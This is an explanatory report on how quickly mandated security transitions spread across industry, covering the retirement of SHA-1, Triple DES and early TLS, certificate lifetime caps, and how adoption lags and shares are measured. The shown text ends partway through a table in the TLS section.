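# How fast mandated security transitions happen across industry, and what that implies for AI safety requirements

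## What is a mandated security transition, and how is its speed measured?

A mandated security transition is a change from one technology or practice to another that an authority requires by a set date. Many of the well-documented cases come from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and shows who sent them. Typically, researchers find a weakness in a widely used method, a standards body publishes a stronger one, and an authority sets a deadline for switching. The move to payment cards with chips, the repair before 2000 of software that stored years as two digits, and orders to US agencies to fix known software flaws followed much the same course.

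Forecasting such a change means estimating what share of those covered will have switched by the deadline and when nearly all of them will have done so. Past cases should help with both estimates, but the published figures are hard to compare. The period measured may start at the discovery of the weakness or the announcement of the deadline, and may end at 50% adoption or at "widespread adoption". Some figures count websites, while others count connections.

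### Who can require a change

A mandate is any requirement with a deadline, whoever issues it. Issuers differ greatly in what they can do to those who don't comply.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body, gives each cryptographic method a status. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) defines these statuses. A deprecated method carries some risk but is still permitted, and the data's owner decides whether to keep using it. A disallowed method is no longer permitted for the stated purpose. "Legacy use" means that an agency may decrypt old files with the old method but may not encrypt new ones. Some NIST standards bind US federal agencies, but private organisations follow them voluntarily, so "disallowed" is only advice to a private bank unless a regulator or a large customer requires compliance.

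Governments and regulators can give orders and impose fines, but often over fewer organisations than headlines suggest. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026), a commentary by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, the order can bind federal agencies but not other organisations such as power companies or universities. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed eight national and regional plans for the same change and classed only Australia's and the United States' as mandatory.

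Industry councils' rules take effect through contracts. A shop that wants to take cards must agree to the card industry's security rules. If it breaks them, the card networks and banks can charge it more, make it bear the cost of fraud or stop processing its payments.

Browser makers have no legal authority over websites, but they are gatekeepers, meaning that they can refuse to work with anyone who has not switched, which most regulators cannot do. *Towards Forward Secure Internet Traffic* (2019) aims its proposals at browser makers because only a handful of firms control the browsers, while server operators are far more numerous. Once a browser drops an old method, it cannot connect securely to a server that supports nothing newer. Browsers can also apply milder pressure. They have reserved certain features for encrypted sites, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn people against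 typing passwords into unencrypted pages (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, 2017).

A gatekeeper that acts too early breaks the web for its own users, so it has reason to wait. *Towards Forward Secure Internet Traffic* speculates that over 99% of servers already had an alternative when most browsers dropped two old methods in 2014 and 2016. If that is right, high compliance at a gatekeeper's deadline partly reflects the choice of date, and not only the gatekeeper's threat.

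Suppliers can also bring about a change without a mandate by turning on a setting by default for all their users, who then switch without doing anything. Much of the early post-quantum adoption that Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured happened this way.

### The cryptographic terms

Most of the cryptographic cases concern the moment when a browser connects to a website, and one such connection involves nearly all the vocabulary.

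Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In the fast methods used to encrypt most data, both sides hold the same key. Triple DES is an old method of this kind, and AES is its replacement.

The two sides first have to agree on that key. Key exchange lets two machines that have never communicated do this over a line that others may be tapping. In the classic version, each machine sends the other a number computed from its own secret. Both can then work out the same key, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two numbers cannot do so in any practical amount of time. LaMacchia (2022) explains in *The Long Road Ahead to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would break the widely used forms of key exchange. An eavesdropper can record traffic today and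 could decrypt it if such a computer is built.

A hash function turns an input of any length, such as a password or a film, into a short digest of fixed length. Changing one letter of the input gives a quite different digest. The function is safe for signing documents only while nobody can construct two inputs that share a digest. SHA-1, the usual choice for years, eventually stopped meeting this condition.

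A digital signature depends on the hash. The signer computes the digest of a document and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer signed exactly this document. A forger who can make two documents with the same digest can obtain a signature on the harmless one and attach it to the other.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and each browser relies on a list of the authorities it trusts. Because certificates expire, within one certificate's lifetime a rule about new certificates reaches every site that stays online.

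Transport Layer Security, or TLS, is the protocol (the shared set of rules) that puts these pieces together. The server presents its certificate, the two machines agree on a key, and they encrypt what follows. Web addresses that begin with "https" use it. TLS has had several versions, the earliest called SSL, and at the start of each connection the machines choose a version both support. An old version can therefore remain supported for years without anyone noticing. This can be harmful because an attacker who interferes with the opening exchange may be able to force both machines to use a weak version that neither would have picked.

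### Where the clock starts and stops

An adoption lag is the time from a stated starting event until a stated share has switched. The clock can reasonably start when researchers disclose the weakness, when a standards body publishes the replacement, when an authority announces the deadline, or when the deadline arrives. It can stop when 50%, 90% or 99% have switched. These four starting points and three thresholds give twelve valid lags for a single transition.

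In an invented example, researchers publish an attack on a cipher in January 2008, and a standards body publishes a replacement in January 2011. In January 2015 a regulator announces that everyone must switch by January 2017. Only half have switched by then, so the regulator postpones the deadline to January 2018. It enforces the new deadline, by which time 90% have switched. The share reaches 99% in January 2020.

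| Clock starts | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness known (2008) | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Replacement published (2011) | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Deadline announced (2015) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| First deadline reached (2017) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The regulator and a critic can both truthfully describe the same transition, yet the regulator may say it took two years, measured from the announcement to the halfway mark, and the critic, using a different measure, may say it took twelve.

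The postponement calls for two more measures, slippage and the share at deadline. Slippage is the time between the first deadline the authority announced and the one it enforced, here one year. The share at deadline is the fraction of those covered that had switched by a given deadline, here 50% at the first and 90% at the enforced one. The share at the first deadline is more useful for forecasting because forecasters don't yet know whether the deadline will move. The share at the enforced deadline can also mislead, since an authority that keeps postponing until most people are ready will always have a high share by then.

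Published figures for transition times often lack a defined start or end. The software industry group SAFECode gave neither when it wrote that replacing a single cryptographic algorithm has historically taken "ten or more years". *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (2026) gives a similar figure of about ten years for SHA-1, measured from the announcement that SHA-1 was deprecated to "widespread adoption", which could mean 60% or 95%.

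The best starting date depends on the purpose. A measure of exposure to attack should count from the day the weakness became known, while a forecast for a new mandate should count from its announcement. LaMacchia, who worked on four such migrations at Microsoft, calls publication of the replacement standard only the first step. Other standards build on the new one, and their committees have to revise them too, so a count from publication includes time when many users could not yet switch.

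Measuring the speed of a transition requires defining "switched" as carefully as the dates. Cloudflare complains that the 2026 order tells agencies to "transition" without defining the term. A system might support the new method, prefer it, or have the old one disabled, and only disabling the old one prevents an attacker from forcing a connection back to the weaker method. The same system can reach these three stages years apart.

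### A share of what?

The measured progress of a transition depends on the denominator, the population over which the share is counted. Suppose a small country has 1,000 websites, and ten large ones receive 70% of all visits. If those ten adopt a new protocol in the first month, 1% of websites have switched, but 70% of visits are protected. Two years later, 500 of the small sites follow. The transition is then about 51% complete by websites and 85% complete by visits, and both figures are correct.

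Real web traffic is more lopsided than that. Xavier (2024), in *The Web unpacked*, estimated from late-2023 traffic data that half of all visits go to about 3,000 of some 354 million registered domains, or to about 60,000 on the most cautious assumptions. This concentration helps explain why, as Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) described, most page visits were encrypted because a minority of popular sites had adopted encryption.

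Server surveys can also understate the use of an obsolete protocol. In *TLS in the wild* (2015), SSL 3 accounted for 0.02% of the servers that researchers probed but 1.74% of the connections they observed. They thought the most likely explanation was outdated client programs that supported only SSL 3.

Counting by use can also mislead, because the share of page loads that are encrypted depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search for the same thing on an encrypted search page and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other presses the Back button after each result, which reloads the search page, so 50% are encrypted.

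Even the share of websites that have made a change depends on which sites are in the denominator. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found 336,919 sites using post-quantum key exchange by default in March 2026. That is 49% of the sites that completed a modern connection in every scan, but only 34% of the million on the researchers' list, some of which they could not reach. For mandates, the natural denominator is usually the set of organisations that must comply, since each of them has a decision to make. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), a study of the servers through which AI agents reach outside tools, counts publishers rather than individual servers for a similar reason.

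### The logistic curve

Inventions can look like single events, but their spread is usually slow and continuous, as the economists Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, observe. Plotted against time, the share of adopters tends to form an S: a slow start, a fast middle and a slow end. Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, finds the shape in the founding of Cistercian monasteries, the American canal network and the replacement of horses by cars. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

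p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

Here p(t) is the share that has switched at time t. The midpoint t0 is when half have switched and the share is growing fastest. The constant k sets the steepness, and at the midpoint the share grows at a rate of k/4 per unit of time.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the share that has switched divided by the share that has not. On a logistic curve the odds equal exp(k(t - t0)), so they grow by a constant factor each year. They rise 81-fold between 10% adoption, where they are 1/9, and 90%, where they are 9, so that stretch takes ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k. With k = 2.2 per year, it takes about two years, and growth briefly peaks at 55 percentage points a year at the midpoint.

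The same method gives the time needed to finish a transition. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11 and takes ln(11)/k, about 1.1 years at this value of k. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes roughly another year. So even on a perfectly regular curve, going from 90% to 99.9% takes about as long as going from 10% to 90%.

Security transitions with k near 2 would be very fast by general standards. In Grübler's collection of 265 technological and social changes in the United States, the most common time to go from 10% to 90% was 15 to 30 years, which corresponds to a k of about 0.15 to 0.3.

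### Why the end of the curve misbehaves

The invented cipher went from 50% to 90% in one year, which fits k = 2.2. With that value, the curve reaches 99% in about February 2019, two years and a month after the midpoint, but the cipher did not reach 99% until January 2020. Real transitions often run later than the curve predicts by much more than this. The last few per cent of systems, which take far longer to change than the rest, are called the long tail.

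One reason is that the formula treats all systems as one population with a single k. Suppose 90% of systems follow the curve with k = 2.2, and the other 10% follow a slower one with k = 0.55 and a midpoint five years later. The total still passes 50% within weeks of the fast group's midpoint and 90% within two years. But it doesn't reach 99% until nine-tenths of the slow group have switched, nine years after the fast group's midpoint. Early data contain almost no information about the slow group, so a curve fitted to them will underestimate how long the last few percent take.

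Some groups are slow to change because they have no supplier to make the change for them, or because their old method still works. For example, software studies reviewed in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* found that most users of popular Java programming interfaces stayed on one version. LaMacchia also points to long support contracts for existing systems and obscure protocols that only a few people maintain. Physical equipment further limits the speed of change. Catalytic converters took 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of American cars, and Grübler suggests this is simply because of how long cars last.

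Defaults also distort the middle of the curve. When one large supplier changes a default setting, thousands of sites move together and the share jumps. It may then hardly move until the next supplier acts. The post-quantum share that Wickramasinghe and colleagues tracked rose by 16 percentage points in four months and by less than two in the next four, even though it was close to the halfway mark, where a logistic curve is steepest.

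## How long did it take to retire SHA-1 and Triple DES?

Most websites' certificates relied on the hash function SHA-1 until 2015. Browsers began refusing SHA-1 certificates about twelve years after the first serious attack on it, but nearly all the switching happened in the last three of those years. Triple DES lasted longer: US agencies could encrypt with it until the end of 2023, 22 years after its replacement came out, and parts of banking still use it.

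### Eight years of instructions

SHA-1 produces a 160-bit digest, so finding two inputs with the same digest by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 cryptographers announced a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. Nobody could yet do that much computing, but the attack would clearly become easier.

NIST had already published a replacement, the stronger SHA-2 family, in 2002. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical and to use only SHA-2 for signatures after 2010. Within weeks of that deadline passing, NIST extended the deadline for new SHA-1 signatures by three years, to 31 December 2013.

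The later limit had little visible effect either. *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014), a report by the web-survey company Netcraft, found that more than 98% of the certificates in use on the web in February 2014 still relied on SHA-1. So did 92% of those issued since the start of the year, including one for NIST's own website, dated 23 January. NIST replaced that certificate after Netcraft pointed this out. Most of the sites surveyed were private and not bound by NIST, so the 98% figure does not measure agencies' compliance. But a US Navy site and several bankruptcy courts had also obtained new SHA-1 certificates that year.

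In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, also recommended that authorities abandon SHA-1 as soon as possible. They did not. Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained in August 2014 that an authority that refused to sell SHA-1 certificates would lose customers to one that still sold them.

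### Dates that browsers could enforce

Microsoft (2013) set the first deadlines backed by a threat of enforcement. On 12 November 2013 it announced that certificate authorities on its trusted list could issue no SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016, and that Windows would reject the remaining ones a year later. However, InfoQ (2013) reported that Microsoft would review the plan in mid-2015 and consider whether much of the industry was unable to switch.

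The Chromium developers complained that certificate authorities did not take the dates seriously, and some authorities argued for 2020 or later. Google's certificate records were consistent with this. SHA-1 certificates that would still be valid after the start of 2016 made up 9.6% of those seen in 2012 and 2013, and 14% once 2014 was included.

Chrome's developers responded by introducing warnings long before the deadline. Chromium's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) based the severity of each warning on when the certificate expired. From November 2014, a site whose SHA-1 certificate expired in 2017 or later had a yellow triangle on its padlock. The next version of Chrome removed the padlock, and the one after that, in early 2015, showed a red cross and struck out the "https". Certificates that expired during 2016 drew milder warnings, and those that expired by the end of 2015 drew none.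 To avoid a warning, a site had to move to SHA-2 or use a SHA-1 certificate that would soon need replacing.

The developers were thinking of MD5, an older hash function. Researchers had broken it in 2004 and exploited its weakness to obtain a fraudulent certificate in 2008, yet Chrome could not drop it until December 2011 because so many systems still depended on it. Even then, some companies' security products stopped working.

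In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum voted 27 to 1 to prohibit new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016 (*Ballot 118*, 2014). The vote made Microsoft's date binding on every certificate authority that browsers trusted, so no authority had to fear losing customers if it stopped issuing them.

The Heartbleed bug happened to speed up the move from SHA-1 to SHA-2. In April 2014 it exposed the private keys of many servers, and about half a million certificates needed urgent replacement. By then, many authorities were using SHA-2 for new certificates. According to Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015), SHA-2 overtook SHA-1 in May 2015. Its share had grown from under 2% to half in fifteen months.

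That autumn, researchers estimated that the computing needed for a SHA-1 collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 to rent, about a tenth of earlier estimates. Microsoft's *SHA-1 Deprecation Update* (2015) raised the possibility of rejecting SHA-1 certificates from June 2016 instead of January 2017. Symantec, a large certificate authority, had just proposed a further year of SHA-1 certificates for a few very large customers, but withdrew the proposal after the new estimate. Neither the deadline for issuing SHA-1 certificates nor the date for rejecting them moved much.

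Chrome began to reject SHA-1 certificates in late January 2017, on the schedule set out in Whalley's *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome* (2016). Firefox did so for all users on 24 February. Microsoft says its browsers followed on 9 May, which was about four months late. Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) reported that a team from the Dutch research centre CWI and Google published the first practical collision on 23 February. In 2014, Chromium had aimed for the web to stop using SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack. It met that goal by about a month, whereas with MD5 it had been seven years late.

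### How long it took

The table shows the time from each of five starting events to the month when half of certificates had switched and to the month when Chrome began rejecting the rest.

| Clock starts | Years to half of certificates (May 2015) | Years to rejection by Chrome (January 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 published (August 2002) | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| Attack announced (February 2005) | 10.3 | 11.9 |
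| NIST's first instruction (March 2006) | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| NIST's first deadline (end of 2010) | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Microsoft's announcement (November 2013) | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The last row is the useful one for forecasting how fast industry will comply with a mandate that a gatekeeper has already promised to enforce. It would be a poor guide to a mandate like NIST's 2006 instruction, which had produced almost no change on the wider web eight years later.

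The certificate counts also allow a test of the logistic curve. The share of certificates that had moved off SHA-1 rose from 1.86% in February 2014 to 50% in May 2015, which implies a k of about 3.2 per year, a very fast rate. On that curve, less than 1% of certificates would still have used SHA-1 by November 2016. *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*, a customer guide from the certificate authority AffirmTrust, puts the figure for that month at 2.5%, about three times as high. The two surveys may have counted differently, but the gap is consistent with a long tail.

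### Was it 35%, 2.5% or 0.8%?

In autumn 2016, weeks before the browsers' cut-off for SHA-1, published figures for its remaining use differed by a factor of more than forty.

| Date | Population counted | Share using SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Certificates in use on the web | over 98% |
| Early 2015 | HTTPS sites among the million most popular, counting only SHA-1 certificates that ran beyond 2015 | 19.5% |
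| May 2016 | Encrypted traffic in Firefox | 3.5% |
| October 2016 | Encrypted traffic in Firefox | 0.8% |
| November 2016 | Certificates found online | 2.5% |
| November 2016 | 11 million websites on public internet addresses | 35% |
| February 2017 | Web traffic reaching sites that Firefox would block | well under 0.1% |

The 19.5% comes from a scan of the certificates on the million most popular sites. The figure includes only certificates that already drew a Chrome warning or soon would, so the full share using SHA-1 was higher. About a third of the flagged certificates were valid into 2017 or later, so their owners would have to replace them early. Even in January 2015, a third of newly issued certificates still used SHA-1.

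The Firefox figures in Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) are based on encrypted traffic, so they mostly reflect popular sites, which had largely switched away from SHA-1.

The 35% comes from Venafi, which sells certificate-management software and so has an interest in a large number. Infosecurity Magazine (2016) described the sample as 11 million websites visible on public IPv4 addresses. Each site counted equally, regardless of traffic. The figure amounts to almost 3.9 million sites, yet Netcraft had found only about a million SHA-1 certificates a year earlier. The difference may arise partly because many sites can share a certificate. A scan by address also probably reaches office equipment and forgotten servers whose certificates never came from a public authority. The forum's ban did not cover those certificates, and browsers had never trusted them automatically.

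InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates* (2016) reported that Venafi itself said the most popular websites had done a good job of moving, so the 0.8% and 35% figures don't contradict each other. A browser maker estimating how many users a cut-off would disturb needed the 0.8%, while the 35% would have been more useful to an attacker looking for neglected machines. Neither figure gives the share of organisations that had complied, which none of the sources listed here measured.

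### Those who could not switch

Some people's devices could not read SHA-2 certificates. In *SHA-1 Deprecation*, a December 2015 post, Cloudflare's head, Prince, put the share at 1.69% of browsers, or over 37 million people. It was 6% in China and about 5% in Cameroon and Yemen, but under 1% in the United States. Many of the devices were old Android phones. Firefox downloads had fallen when Mozilla moved its own site to SHA-2, because people with old browsers could no longer reach the page to download a new one.

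Cloudflare and Facebook proposed a special class of SHA-1 certificate that sites would show only to old browsers. The proposal failed. Sites could keep serving their existing SHA-1 certificates to old browsers for a while but could not renew them.

Payment companies won exceptions to the ban on new SHA-1 certificates. Their card terminals connect to servers over the internet without a browser, but the ban still affected them because some terminals trusted only public certificate authorities. Companies had relied on these authorities partly because using the web's existing system was cheaper than building a private one.

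Worldpay, a large payment processor, forgot to renew some SHA-1 certificates before the end of 2015. Markham (2016), writing on behalf of Mozilla in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, said the company needed nine new ones within days or more than 10,000 terminals would stop working. Mozilla agreed to allow them, on conditions that included publishing every certificate, limiting each to 90 days and marking it as revoked so that Firefox would reject it.

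Andrew Ayer, who took part in the discussion, objected that an exception would lead others not to take deadlines seriously. Supporters of the exception replied that Worldpay could have bought certificates valid for all of 2016 if it had asked just a few weeks earlier, as many other firms had done.

Ayer was at least partly right. By the autumn there was a standing procedure for such requests. The processor TSYS obtained certificates that ran until 10 February 2017, and then First Data asked for time until March on behalf of 300,000 terminals. According to answers that Symantec's Coclin (2016) passed on in *SHA-1 exception request*, many terminals needed only a software update, but some could not support SHA-2 and had to be replaced. Mozilla granted First Data only until 31 December. First Data and Coclin both objected that the deadline fell in the busiest season for shops and that TSYS had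 received longer.

The exceptions were nonetheless narrow, and they allowed a delay of only about a year. The card industry's timetable was looser. Visa required suppliers to stop selling terminals without SHA-2 by April 2017 but set no date for shops to stop using them, as Markham (2016) complained in *SHA-1 exception request*. *Industry Mandated SHA/TLS Updates*, a notice from the payment software supplier Datacap, lists processors' cut-off dates from December 2016 to June 2018. Those dates cover newer versions of TLS as well as SHA-2, so the notice does not show how much of the delay was due to SHA-1 alone.

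### What was left after 2017

Browsers' rejection of SHA-1 did not end all use of it. Companies could keep using it for certificates on their internal networks, and Chrome allowed this by special setting until 2019. Certificate authorities also kept some old SHA-1 certificates of the kind they use to sign other certificates. In January 2026, Dickson (2026) proposed in *Discussion Period Begins* that authorities revoke the last of these by 15 September 2026. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097* (Zacharopoulos, 2026) announced that the forum had passed the ballot, nine years after the browsers' cut-off.

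Federal agencies may still use SHA-1 for some purposes that do not depend on collisions being hard to find, such as certain checks that a message has not changed. NIST (2022) plans to end these uses by 31 December 2030, almost 26 years after the 2005 attack. This time NIST can do more than advise, because it runs the programme that certifies the cryptographic products agencies buy. After 2030, any product that still offers SHA-1 as an approved method will lose its current listing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030* (2022) reported that the government will not be able to buy such products.

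### Triple DES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES uses a 56-bit key, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying possible keys in turn.

Triple DES was a stopgap that let companies keep much of their existing equipment, because it runs DES three times on each block of data, with two or three different keys. NIST published AES, the intended long-term replacement, in 2001. It withdrew DES in May 2005, nearly seven years after a machine cracked it, but continued to allow Triple DES.

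NIST then restricted Triple DES in steps, starting in 2011, when it gave agencies until the end of 2015 to stop encrypting with the weaker two-key version. In 2016 the cryptographers Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent demonstrated a practical attack that also works on the three-key version. Triple DES encrypts data in blocks of only 64 bits, so after a few tens of gigabytes under the same keys, two encrypted blocks will probably match, and each match reveals a little about the data. They recovered a login cookie from a web connection in under two days.

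In 2017 NIST cut the data agencies could encrypt with Triple DES under one set of keys to 2^20 blocks, or about 8 megabytes. In 2019 it deprecated the three-key version and said it would disallow it after 2023. The 2024 rules by Barker and Roginsky allow Triple DES only for decrypting old data.

The end of 2023 came 22 years after AES was published, a little over seven years after the 2016 attack, and a little under five years after the 2019 announcement. These dates mark changes in the rules and give little indication of when people stopped using Triple DES.

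Apple had begun phasing out Triple DES by 2016, according to InfoQ, and the Chrome and Firefox browsers dropped it in 2021. By then this mattered little, because browsers and servers normally chose AES when both supported it.

Much of the remaining use of Triple DES is in banking, where no browser is involved. Chip cards commonly use it to prove that a transaction is genuine, and many terminals use it to protect the customer's PIN on its way to the bank. NIST's rules do not bind banks. Replacing Triple DES means changing cards, terminals and the banks' own hardware, and a terminal cannot switch until the system at the other end supports the new method. Outsiders cannot scan these private networks, so there is no equivalent of Netcraft's monthly counts to show who is late.

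### Shorter certificate lifetimes

The retirement of SHA-1 also showed that long-lived certificates slow a transition. Until April 2015, certificate authorities could sell certificates valid for up to 60 months, and after that for up to 39. Netcraft noted that the accounting firm Deloitte had a SHA-1 certificate, issued in February 2015, that was valid until 2020. If browsers had not rejected SHA-1 certificates, ones like Deloitte's could have stayed in use for more than four years after the ban on new ones.

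The CA/Browser Forum has since shortened the maximum certificate lifetime repeatedly. Under a schedule it approved in April 2025, the limit fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. With a 47-day limit, a ban like the one on SHA-1 would reach every publicly trusted certificate within seven weeks.

A crawl by the security researcher Helme (2026) gives an early measure of the first step. On 13 June 2026, three months after the 200-day cap began, Helme collected 658,294 certificates from the million most popular sites:

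| Lifetime of certificate | Share |
|---|---|
| 47 days or less | 0.3% |
| 48 to 90 days | 77.4% |
| 91 to 200 days | 7.6% |
| 201 to 398 days | 14.7% |

More than three-quarters of the certificates already met the 2027 cap as well. This was mostly because their owners used Let's Encrypt or Google, which issue 90-day certificates and renew them automatically, and not because of any mandate.

The cap affected some of the other certificates. A lifetime of 199 days, just inside the limit, had become the third most common exact value, with 21,966 certificates, and the most common at DigiCert, a large commercial certificate authority.

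The cap applies only to certificates issued after it began, so the 14.7% with longer lifetimes does not measure non-compliance. A rough calculation suggests that the change was on schedule. If owners of year-long certificates renew them evenly through the year, about 23% would have come up for renewal in the 90 days after the cap began. Of the certificates that lasted exactly 199 days or exceeded the cap, 18% were 199-day certificates. Counting everything between 91 and 200 days raises this share to 34%, although some of those sites probably used such lifetimes before the cap. The last certificates issued under the old limit will expire in April 2027, a month after the cap drops to 100 days.

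## How long did it take to switch off early TLS?

The main browsers stopped accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by default in the summer of 2020, almost twelve years after their replacement, TLS 1.2, came out. In 2015 the card industry had ordered companies to stop using TLS 1.0 within 14 months, but it then postponed the deadline by two years. In September 2025 nearly a quarter of popular websites still accepted TLS 1.0, although no current browser would use it unless someone had changed its settings.

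### Four versions and two attacks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published TLS 1.0 in January 1999, 1.1 in April 2006, 1.2 in August 2008 and 1.3 in August 2018. TLS 1.0 differed little from its predecessor SSL 3.0, which the browser company Netscape released in 1996.

In October 2014 Google researchers disclosed POODLE, an attack that forces a connection back to SSL 3.0 and then recovers the encrypted data using about 256 requests per byte. An earlier attack, BEAST, exploited TLS 1.0 to steal the cookie that keeps a user logged in to a website. SSL Labs no longer treats BEAST as a threat in *SSL Pulse*, its monthly scan of 150,000 popular sites, because browsers have worked around it.

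The case against TLS 1.0 was therefore less urgent than the case against SHA-1. Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018), which announced the protocol's removal, mentioned no specific problem that needed immediate action. The main objection was that the protocol could not be modernised. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) explains that both versions rely on SHA-1 to protect the opening exchange and give the two machines no way to choose a stronger hash, so the only remedy is to move to a newer version.

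For years, few sites could require a newer version of TLS. Most browsers did not support TLS 1.2 until the end of 2013, according to Ristic (2016), so a site that dropped TLS 1.0 before then would have turned away many visitors.

### The card industry's deadline

NIST advised against SSL and TLS 1.0 in April 2014. The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council then spent a year consulting the industry. In April 2015 it published a new version of its security standard, which barred companies from relying on SSL or TLS 1.0 to protect card data after 30 June 2016. TLS 1.1 became the minimum, and the council recommended 1.2.

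On 18 December 2015, the PCI Security Standards Council (2015) postponed the deadline, then about six months away, to 30 June 2018. Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, said that the change was technically simple, as early feedback had suggested, but that the council had learned of many business problems in talks with shops, payment processors and banks. The council wanted to protect shops without turning customers away. Companies were also dealing with mobile payments, the end of SHA-1 and, in the United States, the arrival of chip cards. Some payment firms served thousands of international customers, all with different configurations.

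The council did not suspend the rule in the meantime. Gray (2015), in *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*, set out the revised terms:

- Payment processors and other service providers still had to offer TLS 1.1 or higher by June 2016, so that any shop that was ready could switch.
- New systems had to use TLS 1.1 or higher from the start.
- Everyone had to stop using the old versions by 30 June 2018.
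- Card terminals could continue with them after 2018 if someone verified that the known attacks did not work on them.

Until 2018, a company could present a written plan to switch off early TLS instead of switching it off. Companies that take card payments hire approved vendors to scan their systems from outside. Some of the SSL flaws scored 4.3 on the standard severity scale, and companies had to fix anything scoring 4.0 or higher. But if a company was still migrating, it could show the vendor its plan, and the vendor would record an exception. The PCI Security Standards Council instructed assessors in its guidance to accept target dates between June 2016 and June 2018 as "in place with a compensating control", and only a later date counted as a failure.

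Kevin Bocek of Venafi objected in SecurityWeek's *PCI Council Extends Deadline to Migrate Off Vulnerable SSL Encryption* that the delay gave criminals more time to exploit the weakness. Venafi sold certificate software and had an interest in faster change.

Website scans suggest that few companies switched off early TLS well before the extended deadline. Four months after the original deadline, only 0.6% of about 543,000 sites accepted TLS 1.2 and nothing older (avadacatavra, 2016, *Web Compatibility and TLS*). In March 2018, three months before the extended deadline, 88% of popular sites still accepted TLS 1.0, according to SSL Pulse figures cited by DigiCert (2018). By October this had fallen to about 70% (Dark Reading, *Why Killing Off TLS 1.0 & 1.1 Is a Good Thing*).

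The share fell by about 18 percentage points in the seven months around the deadline and by only 8 or 9 in the next sixteen, which suggests that the deadline mattered. These figures do not measure compliance, however, because many of the sites took no card payments.

### The browsers' deadline

On 15 October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. As with SHA-1, they acted when few users would notice. The two versions accounted for 0.5% of Chrome's encrypted connections (Benjamin, 2018, *Modernizing Transport Security*) and under 1% of Edge's (Microsoft, 2018).

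Chrome escalated its warnings as it had for SHA-1. It first showed a message visible only to web developers, then marked sites using the old TLS versions "Not Secure", and planned a full-page warning for Chrome 81 in early 2020. Thompson (2020) reported in *Intent to Remove* that the old versions' share of page loads fell from 0.68% in January 2019 to 0.3% a year later.

The pandemic delayed the plan. Firefox 74 dropped both versions on 10 March 2020, the date given in Mozilla's *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020). Mozilla soon reversed the change because some government sites with COVID-19 information supported nothing newer. On 3 April Thompson announced that Chrome would wait until version 84, due in July. Firefox 78 dropped both versions again that summer, according to Sophos' *Firefox 78 is out with a mysteriously empty list of security fixes*.

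Chrome and Firefox switched off early TLS about four months late. The delay was far longer for Internet Explorer, which many companies kept for old internal software. Microsoft's *Plan for change* (2020) first moved the date from the first half of 2020 to September 2020. Microsoft later postponed it to spring 2021 at the earliest, and finally to 20 September 2022.

After the 2020 change, users could still click past Chrome's warning, and companies could switch the old TLS versions back on for their staff. Chrome did not refuse such connections outright until version 98, in February 2022. That was 3.3 years after the joint announcement, almost the same as the 3.2 years between Microsoft's first SHA-1 announcement and Chrome's rejection of SHA-1 certificates.

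The IETF's formal ban came after most of this. Moriarty and Farrell wrote in RFC 8996, published in March 2021, that TLS 1.0 and 1.1 "MUST NOT be used". The RFC also amended 84 earlier documents, some of which still recommended TLS 1.0 as the most widely deployed version. Böck (2021) commented in *IETF formally deprecates TLS 1.0 and 1.1* that the ban "merely codifies what is already widespread practice". That was true of browsers, but about half of all web servers still accepted the old versions.

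### What servers still accept

The table measures the decline of early TLS in three ways. "Old" means TLS 1.1 or earlier.

| Date | Sites accepting TLS 1.0 | Sites supporting only old versions | Chrome traffic on old versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 98% | – | – |
| March 2018 | 88% | – | – |
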